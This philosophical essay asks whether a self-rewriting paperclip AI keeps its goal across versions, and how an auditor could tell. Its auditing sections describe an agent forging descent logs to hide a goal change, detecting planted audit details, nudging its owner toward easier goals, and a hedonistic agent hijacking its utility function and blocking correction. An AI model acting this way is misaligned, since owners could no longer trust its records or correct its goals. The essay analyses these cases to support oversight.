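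Relationists such as Rachel Goodman and Aidan Gray say that informational processes connect the representations, which need not resemble each other in content or vehicle. Murez replies that thinkers coordinate their thoughts by reusing the same vehicle. He argues that any computational process can exploit the identity of two vehicles, so a well-designed system would probably use it to encode the identity of things outside the system. He also cites Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024), who recorded from human hippocampal neurons and found that a pronoun reactivates the same cells as the noun it stands for. Unlike relationism, Murez's theory predicts such a result.

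That evidence favours Murez for pronouns, though a relationist could answer that the reactivation is the process that links the two thoughts. It also has little bearing on successive versions of a machine. Murez offers his theory to explain the mechanism behind coordination at a given time, not how a thinker acquires it over time. Software engineers can build either design, with two routines reading one stored record or a table joining two separate records, and an auditor can check which they used.

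Goodman accepts that coordination stops the regress within one mind but doubts that anything similar is needed between minds, because a hearer who learns from someone else that b is F can rely on her own belief that a is b. *Critical Notice* replies that hearers often just adopt a speaker's belief, which is hard to explain unless they take for granted that they and the speaker are thinking about the same thing.

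After a rewrite, version B might treat version A's records as its own memories, or it might read them as reports from another machine, using a table that matches version A's "paperclip" to its own "wire clip". If it relies on the table, it can coherently doubt that the two terms refer to the same things. By the condition of cognitive difference, version B would then have a different concept from version A, even if the table is correct and both terms do refer to the same things. The owner might not mind this difference, but the auditor would have to check the table.

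### When the surroundings change slowly

Schroeter and Schroeter test their account on a man who once saw Luciano Pavarotti floating in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Later somebody moves him to Twin Earth without his knowledge. After many years there he sees Pavarotti's double floating in a hotel pool, remembers the lake, and concludes that Pavarotti is doing the same thing now as then. Philosophers of this case disagree about what he is thinking:

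- Recanati holds that the man's "Pavarotti" file no longer refers determinately to either singer. His inference has a valid form, but its subject is indeterminate.
- Simon Prosser holds that the whole file may come to refer to the double. The inference is then valid, but the memory has become false, because the double was never at Lake Taupo.
- Schroeter and Schroeter hold that the memory is still about the original singer and still true, while the new perception is about the double. The man's conclusion depends on an ambiguity that he has no way to notice.

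Recanati and Prosser want to preserve the principle that a rational thinker can tell whether two thoughts in the same piece of reasoning involve the same concept. Schroeter and Schroeter give it up to preserve the man's evidence. What he saw at the lake supports a belief about the original singer, but not one about somebody he had not yet met.

Suppose that version A's goal file never changes, but over ten years the "paperclip" section of the catalogue it consults fills up, entry by entry, with plastic ties for closing bags. If we extend Prosser's view to goals, the machine now has a goal of making bag ties. If we extend the Schroeters' view, its old goal may still be about paperclips, in which case the machine has mistaken bag ties for paperclips.

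The argument from evidence does not apply well to goals, because a goal doesn't need supporting evidence the way a memory does. The owner's original instruction may take the place of that evidence. There is a good case for the old content if the owner asked for paperclips when the catalogue listed nothing else, but not if the owner told the machine to follow the catalogue however it changed. In both cases, the current catalogue is still the better guide for predicting next month's output.

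### Copies, mergers and implanted memories

Branching causes less trouble for concepts than for persons. Two copies of version A in different factories would both continue its tradition and share a concept through their common ancestor, even if they never communicated. If one factory's catalogue then changed, an interpreter could separate that copy's later thoughts from the rest.

The difficulty comes when one thinker holds two branches. Kripke's Peter has one file for Paderewski the pianist and another for Paderewski the statesman. Both files belong to the public tradition, so each shares a concept with the public. But by the condition of cognitive difference, they do not share a concept with each other, so sameness of concept would not be transitive. Schroeter and Schroeter accept that this is a compelling objection to their conditions as stated. They think a further condition must exclude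 such splits, but they refer to work by Samuel Cumming instead of formulating it.

Goodman uses a similar case with two people to argue against theories on which communication consists in sharing a sense. By transitivity, the two people associate the same sense with "Paderewski", but they would understand each other only by luck.

A rewrite could easily leave version B in Peter's position. The rewrite might make two copies of version A's paperclip entry, one for production and one for stocktaking, and revise them separately. Version B could then exclude flimsy clips from its stock figures but keep making them, without detecting any conflict. An auditor would then do better to find out which entry controls the machinery than to ask whether version B has kept "the" concept.

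Merging produces the opposite confusion. Suppose the company combines version A's memory with that of a machine that made hair clips, and files everything under "clip". Someone who learns that she has mistaken identical twins for one person can sort her old beliefs by which twin each one came from. An auditor with good records could sort the two machines' old notes in the same way. But a goal of making as many clips as possible, formed after the merger, would descend from both sets of notes. Like the conclusion about Pavarotti, it might have no determinate content, even though the machine would still make clips, probably of whichever kind was cheaper.

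Implanted memories raise the question of which causes count as descent. Schroeter and colleagues imagine a lawyer, Fred, who often sees a flamboyantly dressed woman on his tram. Years later he wonders what became of her. His thought is about her, not an identical twin he might have imagined, because it descends through memory from his seeing her. A false memory of seeing her, created from nothing, would lack this connection even if it matched a real memory in every detail.

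Schroeter and Schroeter accept the more surprising consequence that "Swampman", an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson created by accident, would share none of our concepts. By the same reasoning, a chance duplicate of version A would not share its concept of a paperclip. They grant that many will find this implausible, but reply that the matching model also conflicts with common sense, because on that model Putnam's concept of an elm could change whenever he learned more about which experts to trust. But a chance duplicate would be as good as the original for the factory's owner, at least at first, which is a strong reason not to use descent as the only test.

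Most implanted records have a history. If an engineer writes into version B's memory that it inspected a thousand paperclips last Tuesday, the record may be false, but she used her own concept of a paperclip to write it. Version B could pick up that concept in the ordinary way, by reading the word. A true record copied from a machine that used "paperclip" to mean staples could do more harm, because version B would inherit the wrong meaning. An auditor therefore needs to know where each record came from as well as whether it is true.

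### Long chains

Gradual drift makes it possible to argue that a concept's reference can never change:

1. Version 1's "paperclip" refers to paperclips.
2. If one version's "paperclip" refers to paperclips, so does the next version's, because neighbouring versions differ too little to justify a new reference.
3. So every later version's "paperclip" refers to paperclips.

The conclusion is false if version 1,000 uses the word only for bag ties, yet it would be arbitrary to pick any one version as the first to change. Schroeter and Schroeter raise this problem against their own view, using the example of the man on Twin Earth. After ten years, what his new "Pavarotti" thoughts refer to has clearly changed, but there is no particular moment when it changed.

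Schroeter and Schroeter reply that strict sameness of concept is an idealisation. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't interact, but it describes real patterns and works well within a certain range. Similarly, we can treat concepts as having sharp borders as long as we don't reason across a period of transition. Biologists face similar borderline cases when one species evolves into another. During a transition there may be no fact about which concept a thought involves, and interpreters can describe it however suits their purposes. Schroeter and Schroeter add that the matching model has vague borders too, because there is no principled way to decide how closely two sets of dispositions must agree.

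This seems right as a defence of concepts, since a vague border allows clear cases on both sides. It is less helpful to someone who has to approve or reject version 501. An engineer can tell when the gas law is becoming unreliable by measuring temperature. Schroeter and Schroeter say that interpreters are implicitly sensitive to transitions, but the man on Twin Earth never notices his own, and an auditor who sees only versions 500 and 501 is no better placed. Comparing each version with version 1 as well as with its immediate predecessor would help. If the comparison with version 1 gives no clear answer, it makes sense to treat the goal as changed, because the auditor's purpose is to protect the owner.

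### What could serve as the link in software

In people, the links come from automatic processes that a thinker can't inspect or rewrite at will. Software has several possible counterparts, most of which can be edited. Version B might keep a variable name or a file from version A, or its programs might keep reading the same stored record. In a trained system, version B's weights might start as a copy of version A's and change through further training, or version B might be a new network that learned from version A's outputs.

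A name is the weakest of these links, as the copied "is_paperclip" instruction showed. A surviving file is better evidence if the programs that use it have also survived, because a file that nothing reads doesn't affect what the machine pursues. Shared weights are a causal link, but further training can change what they do, so the auditor still has to check for congruence.

A system that can edit the links between its states can also forge them. For example, version A could put a thumbtack goal in the old paperclip file, keep the file's name and date, and write a history in which every change looks small. Even a rewrite not meant to deceive can make a genuine line of descent look broken by losing its records. On the relational model, version B's state must actually have come from version A's, and a log is only evidence that it did. A log that the system cannot write to is better evidence.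 Proofs about successors also raise the problem of checks that a system can edit.

If the company has kept a copy of version A and can repeat the rewrite, the auditor can also test the link directly. The auditor could add a harmless detail to the copy's paperclip records, such as that one supplier stamps its clips with a star. If the new version B uses this detail when it plans how to make or identify paperclips, information has passed from the old file to the state that now guides those plans, which a forged history alone would not cause. If the detail has disappeared, the rewrite may have cut the link or just discarded a fact that seemed useless, so the auditor should repeat the trial with details that matter more to production. A system that recognised the trial could keep the detail on purpose while changing the goal, so the auditor should plant details that the system has no reason to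 suspect.

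## Telling a refined goal from a replaced one

Version B could inherit version A's paperclip file intact, and the file could still leave some questions unresolved, such as Petersen's about staples, 20-nanometre clips and clips that nobody could ever use. A sample clip would not settle them. If the owner hands version A a clip and asks for more like it, the request doesn't specify in what respect they should be alike, since the clip has a history and some dust on it as well as a shape.

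Any answer version B gives changes its conception of a paperclip, but only some answers change its goal. If it decides that a scratched clip counts, it has probably just filled in a detail. If it decides that only the counter's reading matters, it has a new goal. Most of Petersen's cases seem to fall somewhere between filling in a detail and adopting a new goal, but an old argument implies that no case can fall between them.

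### Hume's dilemma

Suppose version B revises its final goal. If it has a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some standard the machine already accepted, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma because it supports David Hume's thesis that beliefs cannot alter a goal unless some further goal is already in place.

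Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, restates the problem in terms of machine learning. If a cosmic ray rearranges a system and happens to improve it, the system has not learned anything. Learning requires an error signal, which measures how far the system's performance is from what it should be. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself that its queen was worth more than its knights. Its standard for judging moves was winning, so it would give up its queen to win. To learn that winning was the wrong goal, it would need another standard to judge winning by, and winning would then have been a means to meeting that standard.

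Under the dilemma, an auditor could conclude only that version B has found a better means to a goal version A already had, or that it has a different goal. Human cases are harder to classify. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Petersen observes that we could describe this as a new final goal, or say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and learned how to get it. But "happiness" is very vague until someone specifies what it consists of, and doing that is hard to distinguish from choosing a goal.

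### Making a vague goal definite

Specificationists reply to Hume that people often reason about ends by making a vague end more definite. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French public bodies and the contractor Matra spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A traveller would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping. Somebody stuck in traffic might well want this built, but no supplier could bid on a part for it until the designers had finished deciding what they wanted.

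Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins wrote the key early papers, in 1962 and 1975. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Wiggins developed Aristotle's distinction between a means to an end and a constituent of it. A drug is a means to relief from pain, but dinner with friends may be part of what a good evening consists in, so someone who decides on the dinner has settled part of what the end is. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that Aristotle did deny that we deliberate about ends, because he thought that nature sets them and that they are not in our power. She allows that we can reflect on them in other ways, including by specifying them. Aristotle's reason would not apply to a machine that can edit its own goals.

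In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends, and distinguishes it from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding a means. In a 1990 article, he had given conditions for one norm to count as a specification of another. Roughly, whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the old norm and give details such as when, where, how or by whom. "Make paperclips from recycled steel" meets these conditions as a version of "make paperclips", but "make thumbtacks" does not, because a system could make thumbtacks without making any paperclips.

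Specification still needs a standard, or version B could fill in the details arbitrarily. In the dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how someone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when other ends, some of them in conflict with it, bear on the choice. Petersen's answer is coherence. The agent looks for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, and any of them can be revised. He argues that this standard has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself, so it avoids both horns of the dilemma.

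Petersen weakens that answer in his later paper, where he says we could call maximal coherence the agent's true, final and unlearnable goal. Paperclips would then be a means to coherence, which brings back Hume's first horn. He adds that no agent could seek coherence for its own sake, without other goals to make coherent, and that Richardson would not accept coherence as the final umpire. The earlier answer seems better, since a bookkeeper who corrects a sum follows the rules of arithmetic but still aims at an accurate budget.

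### What coherence can rule out

Coherence rules out some goals. In Petersen's examples, a coherent agent can't both demand and prohibit clips shorter than 20 nanometres, or aim to make clips from a material it believes does not exist. But making thumbtacks is as coherent a goal as making paperclips. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's point that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. So the coherence of version B's goal is no evidence that it is the same as version A's.

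Coherence also doesn't determine what should change when a goal conflicts with a belief. Someone who wants grapes and believes they are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, and either response removes the conflict. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) adds that the most coherent theory can change radically with small changes in circumstances, so an agent that always adopted the most coherent goals might never settle on any. A machine that rewrites itself often could therefore go through a long series of goals, each sensible when adopted.

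Petersen's main example concerns the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel told him to apply his own theories, Raiffa is supposed to have replied that this was serious. In fact he and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives, then acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. Petersen invents scores for a simpler version with three objectives and tries two sets of weights:

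| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard's first total is 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67, and the other totals are calculated the same way. Harvard leads by two points on research and on comfort but trails by five on culture, so Columbia wins whenever culture gets more than two sevenths of the total weight. The scores don't determine how much weight culture should get, and both sets of weights are coherent.

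Petersen denies that the choice of weights is therefore arbitrary. People worry over such decisions because they think one combination would be better for them, and he takes this as a sign that the weights are an attempt to capture some further, underspecified value, such as happiness. But the worry shows only that people believe there is a better answer. The Raiffas were sensible to check their decision by sleeping on it for a week, because this could give them evidence that the scores did not contain.

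The table suggests a more exact definition of refinement. The three objectives rank some pairs of options before anyone chooses weights. For example, if Harvard had scored 9 on culture, it would have matched Columbia there and beaten it on the other two objectives, so any positive weights would favour it. Choosing weights ranks the remaining pairs without reversing any of these rankings. A refinement of a goal could then be any change that adds rankings without reversing any, and a replacement would be a change that reverses at least one.

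This definition fits a maximising agent better than Richardson's condition does. If version B counts only sturdy clips, every clip it makes would also have counted for version A, so the condition seems to hold. But if version A had already settled on counting every clip, then as a maximiser it would prefer 1,000 flimsy clips to 500 sturdy ones, and version B reverses that preference. If version A had not settled whether flimsy clips count, version B has only added a ranking.

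Refining a goal can change behaviour, however. Both sets of weights refine the same three objectives, but they would lead Raiffa to choose different universities. Similarly, version A could have two successors, one that counts flimsy clips and one that rejects them. Both would have refined version A's goal, but their goals would conflict. So even if version B's goal is a refinement of version A's, version B may not make what the owner wants.

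Under this definition, some changes that look like simplifications also count as replacements. Bostrom notes that an agent may have reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Suppose version A's goal excludes clips in simulated worlds, and it drops this clause because it expects never to run such a simulation. If simulated clips now count, version B's goal is a replacement. Version B might make the same clips as version A for years, but it would act differently if someone gave it a computer large enough to simulate them.

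### Changing beliefs about a fixed goal

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes another way for an agent to learn what its goal involves. In his example, which Petersen discusses, the agent's goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in a certain envelope. The agent can gather evidence about what he wrote, but Bostrom says that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal," so its final goal stays the same.

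Such an agent considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the correct one. A background rule, which Bostrom calls the value criterion, determines what "correct" means. In the example, the correct function is the one that matches the contents of the envelope. To score a possible world w, the agent takes the weighted average:

Score(w) = P(U₁ is correct, given w) × U₁(w) + P(U₂ is correct, given w) × U₂(w) + …

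Suppose the factory has enough wire for 1,000 flimsy clips or 500 sturdy ones, and the agent is unsure which of two functions is right. U₁ counts every clip, and U₂ counts only clips that can hold paper. If the agent gives U₂ a probability of 30 per cent, the flimsy clips score 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 and the sturdy ones score 500, because both functions count them, so it makes flimsy clips. If it then reads some of the owner's letters and raises the probability of U₂ to 60 per cent, the flimsy clips score only 400, and it switches to sturdy ones without changing its final goal.

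This shows clearly how an agent can learn about a final goal, and it may make the agent safer in the meantime. Petersen notes that an agent unsure what the envelope contains would have little incentive to harm people, since doing so would probably violate the values inside. But the approach has several drawbacks.

It leaves most of the original difficulty unsolved, because somebody still has to write a value criterion that the agent can apply and that people can control. Strictly speaking, that criterion is the agent's real final goal, so the agent has not escaped Hume's dilemma by learning a new one. The calculation is also, in Bostrom's words, "wildly computationally intractable", so a real machine would have to approximate it. The average makes sense only if the candidate functions share a scale. Multiplying U₂ by ten would not change how U₂ ranks outcomes, but when U₂ has a probability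 of 30 per cent, it would raise the score of the sturdy clips to 1,850 and reverse the agent's first decision.

The agent may also have an incentive to arrive at an easier goal. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts its goals to fit what it can get instead of adjusting its beliefs to fit its goals. He cites a result by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter about a related design, which learns its utility function from rewards. A standard agent of this kind has an incentive to steer its evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter propose a remedy but doubt how generally it works. In the factory, version B might send the owner a questionnaire whose wording invites the answer that flimsy clips are fine.

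An auditor has to compare the two versions' value criteria, then ask whether the evidence supports the change in probabilities. The wording of the criterion matters because an agent whose criterion refers to whatever the envelope contains could choose its own values by replacing the letter. It would gain nothing by doing so if the criterion referred to what Bostrom wrote. The direction of the changes also matters. One revision that makes clips easier to produce may be an honest discovery, but ten in a row would suggest that the agent is adjusting the goal to suit itself.

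### When a new answer changes the subject

To apply the test of reversed rankings, an auditor has to know what version A had already settled, and a vague goal may leave even that unclear. Philosophers have faced the same problem in deciding whether two people disagree about one subject or are talking about different things.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people with rival conceptions of justice can share the same concept of it. They can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people when assigning basic rights, and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. By this criterion, version B has refined the goal if its conception and version A's both fill in the details of the same abstract description. For paperclips, the description might be "a small device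 that grips sheets of paper together". The verdict depends on how abstract the description is, since "a small piece of office hardware" would also include thumbtacks.

Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and its conceptions to explain instructions. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly has some examples in mind, but he may accept that one of them was wrong. He has given them the concept of fairness and left them to work out the best conception. A list of rules would not have given them that freedom. This suggests testing whether version B has answered a question that its instructions left to it. A machine told to make paperclips may have to decide whether plastic ones count. But if the owner ordered a specific part by its catalogue number, a machine that makes something else because it seems a better clip has exceeded its instructions.

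In what Rudolf Carnap called explication, a theorist replaces a vague concept with one that should be similar to it, precise, fruitful and as simple as possible. Zoologists, for example, adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales, because it supports more general laws. P. F. Strawson objected that a scientific substitute doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, because it changes the subject. On Carnap's criterion, a change is acceptable if the new concept is similar enough and more useful, but Strawson's objection suggests asking whether it still answers the question that the old concept raised.

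A self-modifying system is a difficult case for Carnap's criteria. "Object that passes the scan" is more precise than "paperclip", simpler to apply and more fruitful for planning production, and in an ordinary factory it covers nearly the same things. Carnap did not require perfect similarity, because scientists can judge whether a substitute serves their purposes. But if version B judges by its own purposes, it may choose the substitute that is easiest to maximise. Strawson's question, whether the substitute still addresses the original problem, is a useful safeguard. The owner wanted to know how many clips there were, and a count of passed scans answers that only as long as the scanner is reliable.

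Herman Cappelen argues that a topic can survive a change in what a word applies to. People who use "salad" for different ranges of dishes can still be discussing salad, and it may be true to say they agree about it. He thinks there are limits, but that they vary with context and no general theory fixes them. On his view, version B has kept to the topic if people could truthfully report both versions as pursuing paperclips. This test fits ordinary speech but is too permissive for an auditor. A report that both machines "make paperclips" could be true in a conversation about stationery and still leave out the difference between 500 sturdy clips and 1,000 useless ones.

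Amie Thomasson appeals instead to function. If a concept does a job for the people who use it, a revised concept that does the same job can be a continuation of the old one, even if it applies to different things. Cappelen replies that concepts often have many functions or no real function, and that the only safe description of a concept's function may be trivial, for instance that "salmon" serves to talk about salmon. This reply is weaker for paperclips, because people made them to hold paper, and the factory uses the concept to pick out objects that customers can use for this. But function alone is too broad a test, because staples also hold paper.

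The test of function and the test of reversed rankings give different answers to Petersen's questions. Suppose that version A always threw staples out and never met any of the other cases:

| What version B decides | Does it reverse a settled ranking? | Does it keep the function of holding paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Staples count | Yes | Yes |
| Clips 20 nanometres long count | No | No |
| Clips that snap at the first use count | No | No |
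| Clips in a simulated world count | No | Only for simulated paper |
| Usable clips count even if no paper is left | No | Yes, if the capacity is enough |

An auditor who relied only on version A's settled rankings would accept the tiny clips, and one who relied only on function would accept the staples, so it seems best to require both tests. The last row shows that even both may not be enough, because "holding paper" can mean being able to hold it or having some chance of doing so. If nobody had thought of a world without paper, the auditor can't tell from either version's record which meaning applies, and should ask the owner before version B acts on its own answer.

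### Goals that mention the agent

Version A might want there to be as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, or it might want to make as many as possible itself. Two duplicates with the first goal would share wire, while two with the second might steal it from each other. If version A copies the instruction "maximise the paperclips that I make" into version B, the word "I" refers to version B. The instruction has the same wording and plays the same role in reasoning, but the goal concerns different paperclips unless version B is the same agent as version A.

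Someone therefore has to decide whether it is. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we might pick out software agents as "teleological threads", on the basis of their final goals rather than their bodies, memories or abilities. This works for the first goal, because we can say what it would take to fill the world with paperclips without mentioning any agent. For the second it leads in a circle:

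1. Version B's goal is version A's goal only if version B is the same agent as version A.
2. Version B is the same agent as version A only if it has version A's goal.

If the auditor assumes that there is one agent, the goals match, which confirms the assumption. Assuming two agents is also self-confirming, because the goals then differ. Both verdicts are consistent, so the two rules can't decide between them. The auditor needs another test of whether the agent is the same, such as continuous memory or a continuous record of descent. The owner can avoid the problem by writing the goal without "I", for instance as a goal about the clips made in a particular factory. Even for impersonal goals, one of Bostrom's threads may include more agents than an owner would like, because a rival firm's machine with the same goal as version A would belong to the same thread.

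Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit took this to show that some final goals are irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at choosing means to his ends, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

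Sharon Street describes such a life in more detail in a paper that Petersen quotes. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Street calls her "a person at war with herself". Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, agrees that preferences which flip at midnight would put the agent's selves at different times in conflict, but argues for a different interpretation of Parfit's case.

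Petersen argues that Hortense seems to change her final goal twice a week, so by Bostrom's own account of why agents protect their goals, she is not choosing her means well. Bostrom could answer that she has one odd goal that takes elaborate means to achieve. The circle reappears here, since we can describe Hortense as one agent whose goals change or as two agents who share a body. Street also imagines a creature that still feels pain on Tuesdays but is calmly indifferent to it. Petersen thinks this creature has the single, ordinary goal of avoiding the distress that pain usually causes. A goal that looks divided may therefore be uniform under a better description, and an auditor should look for such a description before deciding that version B's goal has changed.

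Hortense also suggests a practical test. If version A expects version B to share its goal, it has little reason to hide wire from version B or lock it into contracts. Such precautions would be evidence that version A expects the goal to change, but not conclusive evidence, because people also bind their future selves against laziness, and version A could be wrong about its successor.

### Whether reasoning could change the goal

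Petersen uses ideas from Bostrom to build an argument for ethical superintelligence. A paperclip agent with a complex goal has to learn the goal's details by seeking coherence, including coherence with its future selves. For software, no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the agent's predecessors. The agent should see itself as its designers' successor and so specify its goal in a way they would recognise, which favours useful paperclips. The designers' goals are entangled with other people's, so the agent ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

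The backward step is the weakest. An agent has reason to preserve its goal in its successors because they will help to achieve it, but that is no reason to adopt the goals of the people who built it. A coherent agent might regard its designers only as the cause of its goal. Petersen accepts that his argument does not apply to an agent with a simple, fully specified goal, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent.

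Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the idea that a rational agent would keep its final goal. The usual argument for that idea, which he calls the finality argument, is that an agent judges every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal would make it harder to achieve, so the agent will never change it. Bostrom already allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, change its goals because other agents care what they are, or have a final goal of becoming compassionate. Formal results about when an agent preserves its utility function depend on excluding such cases.

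Totschnig first objects that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world. He rejects Petersen's suggestion that exact measurements could hold a goal fixed. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, which depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would have to choose between what its writers meant and what they would have meant had they known modern chemistry. Totschnig grants that the goal may stay the same in name, but holds that an agent that reinterprets it is, for all practical purposes, deciding its own goal.

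That conclusion goes too far because, like holism, it implies that an agent could not learn about its goal without losing it. But Totschnig is right that an unchanged label gives the owner little protection.

Totschnig's second, more ambitious objection is that a general AI would adopt only goals it considered valid, because it would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves and is moot without such a basis. He says this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, and he calls the argument incontrovertible. But an agent can recognise that a goal has no justification and still pursue it. Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal allows for this. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, Bostrom argues, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

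Suppose, though, that Totschnig is right, and that version B stops making paperclips because it can find no value that they serve, and makes medical supplies instead. The change might be rational, and the owner might come to approve of it. It would still be a replacement, and an auditor can tell this without deciding where values come from, because version B prefers a world with fewer paperclips and more bandages, while version A would have preferred the opposite.

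## Checking an agent whose goal is a written utility function

If version A's goal is a written utility function, some of the vagueness behind Petersen's questions disappears, because whoever wrote the function had to give flimsy clips a number. An auditor who can read both versions' functions can also test exactly whether the goal is the same. Two utility functions over the same outcomes express the same preferences if and only if the auditor can turn one into the other by multiplying every number by the same positive amount and then adding the same amount to each.

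### Applying the rescaling test

Suppose version A's function covers three outcomes, and the auditor wants to compare it with two functions that version B might have:

| | Usable clips | Flimsy clips | No clips | Coin flip between usable clips and none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| First candidate for version B | 25 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Second candidate for version B | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

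The first candidate doubles version A's numbers and adds 5, so it expresses the same goal. The second puts the three outcomes in the same order but expresses a different goal. Version A would choose the coin flip, worth 5, over a certain batch of flimsy clips, worth 4. A machine with the first function would also choose the coin flip (15 to 13), but one with the second would choose the flimsy clips (6 to 5). The factory could easily face this choice, for instance if a new process made a usable batch half the time and ruined the wire otherwise.

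Rescaling is harmless because the average of the rescaled numbers is the old average rescaled, so the same gamble always has the highest average. Any other change alters the agent's preferences between some gambles. For example, a gamble might give usable clips with some probability and otherwise none. Version A is indifferent between this gamble and flimsy clips when that probability is (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4. The first candidate is also indifferent at (13 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 0.4, but the second is indifferent at 0.6. Two agents with the same preferences must have the same indifference probability for every outcome. Once someone chooses numbers for the best and worst outcomes, these probabilities determine the numbers for all the others, so two functions that express the same preferences can differ only by a rescaling.

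The auditor can use two outcomes to work out the multiplier and the constant relating the old utility function to the new one, then check whether they hold for the other outcomes. A single mismatch shows that the preferences differ. Agreement is harder to establish when there are too many outcomes to list, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

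A complete utility function already ranks every outcome and every gamble, so it cannot be refined (given new rankings without reversing any existing ones). Any change other than a rescaling therefore reverses some ranking, unless the new function gives every outcome the same number. Such a function is version A's function multiplied by zero, and it expresses no preferences.

Three mistakes are easy to make when applying the test:

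- Adding a constant to every day instead of every outcome. Suppose a machine adds up daily scores, and one plan earns 10 points in a day and then shuts the machine down, while another earns 4 points on each of two days. The first plan wins by 10 to 8. If an engineer adds 5 points for each day of operation, the second wins by 18 to 15, and the machine has acquired a reason to keep running.
- Ignoring how much the machine discounts the future. If tomorrow's points count for 90 per cent of today's, it will prefer 10 points tomorrow to 6 today. If they count for only half, it will take the 6.
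- Confusing preferences with beliefs. Version B might have exactly version A's function and still refuse the new process, because it has learned that the process works only 30 per cent of the time.

### The argument for goal preservation

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would keep its final goal, and Bostrom developed the argument. On this argument, Version A would refuse to become a thumbtack machine, because its present function counts paperclips and it expects such a machine to make none. The auditor might hope to skip the comparison for this reason, but Totschnig disputes the argument.

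Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. At each step in their model, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying each by γ (gamma), a factor less than 1, once for every step of delay. The highest possible expected total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

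Each action also has a second part, which sets the utility function or the policy the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The history includes everything the agent has observed, so an agent can learn without changing its policy. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore do not count as self-modification in this model.

### Three ways to value the future

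Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its current policy would still choose them, even if it has modified itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

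Suppose a factory's machine scores 0.8 a day by making clips, and somebody offers it a new utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. After the switch it would have no reason to make clips, so suppose it would stop the next day. With γ at 0.9, the three agents would evaluate the offer as follows:

| Agent | Total if it keeps its function | Total if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
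| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps its function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. In their example, a program plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and it receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with "return 1". A hedonistic program would use the bug, and would then only have to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving and could be hard to stop, but it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

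An ignorant agent sees no difference between two plans that have the same actions in the world but change the agent in different ways. It could therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

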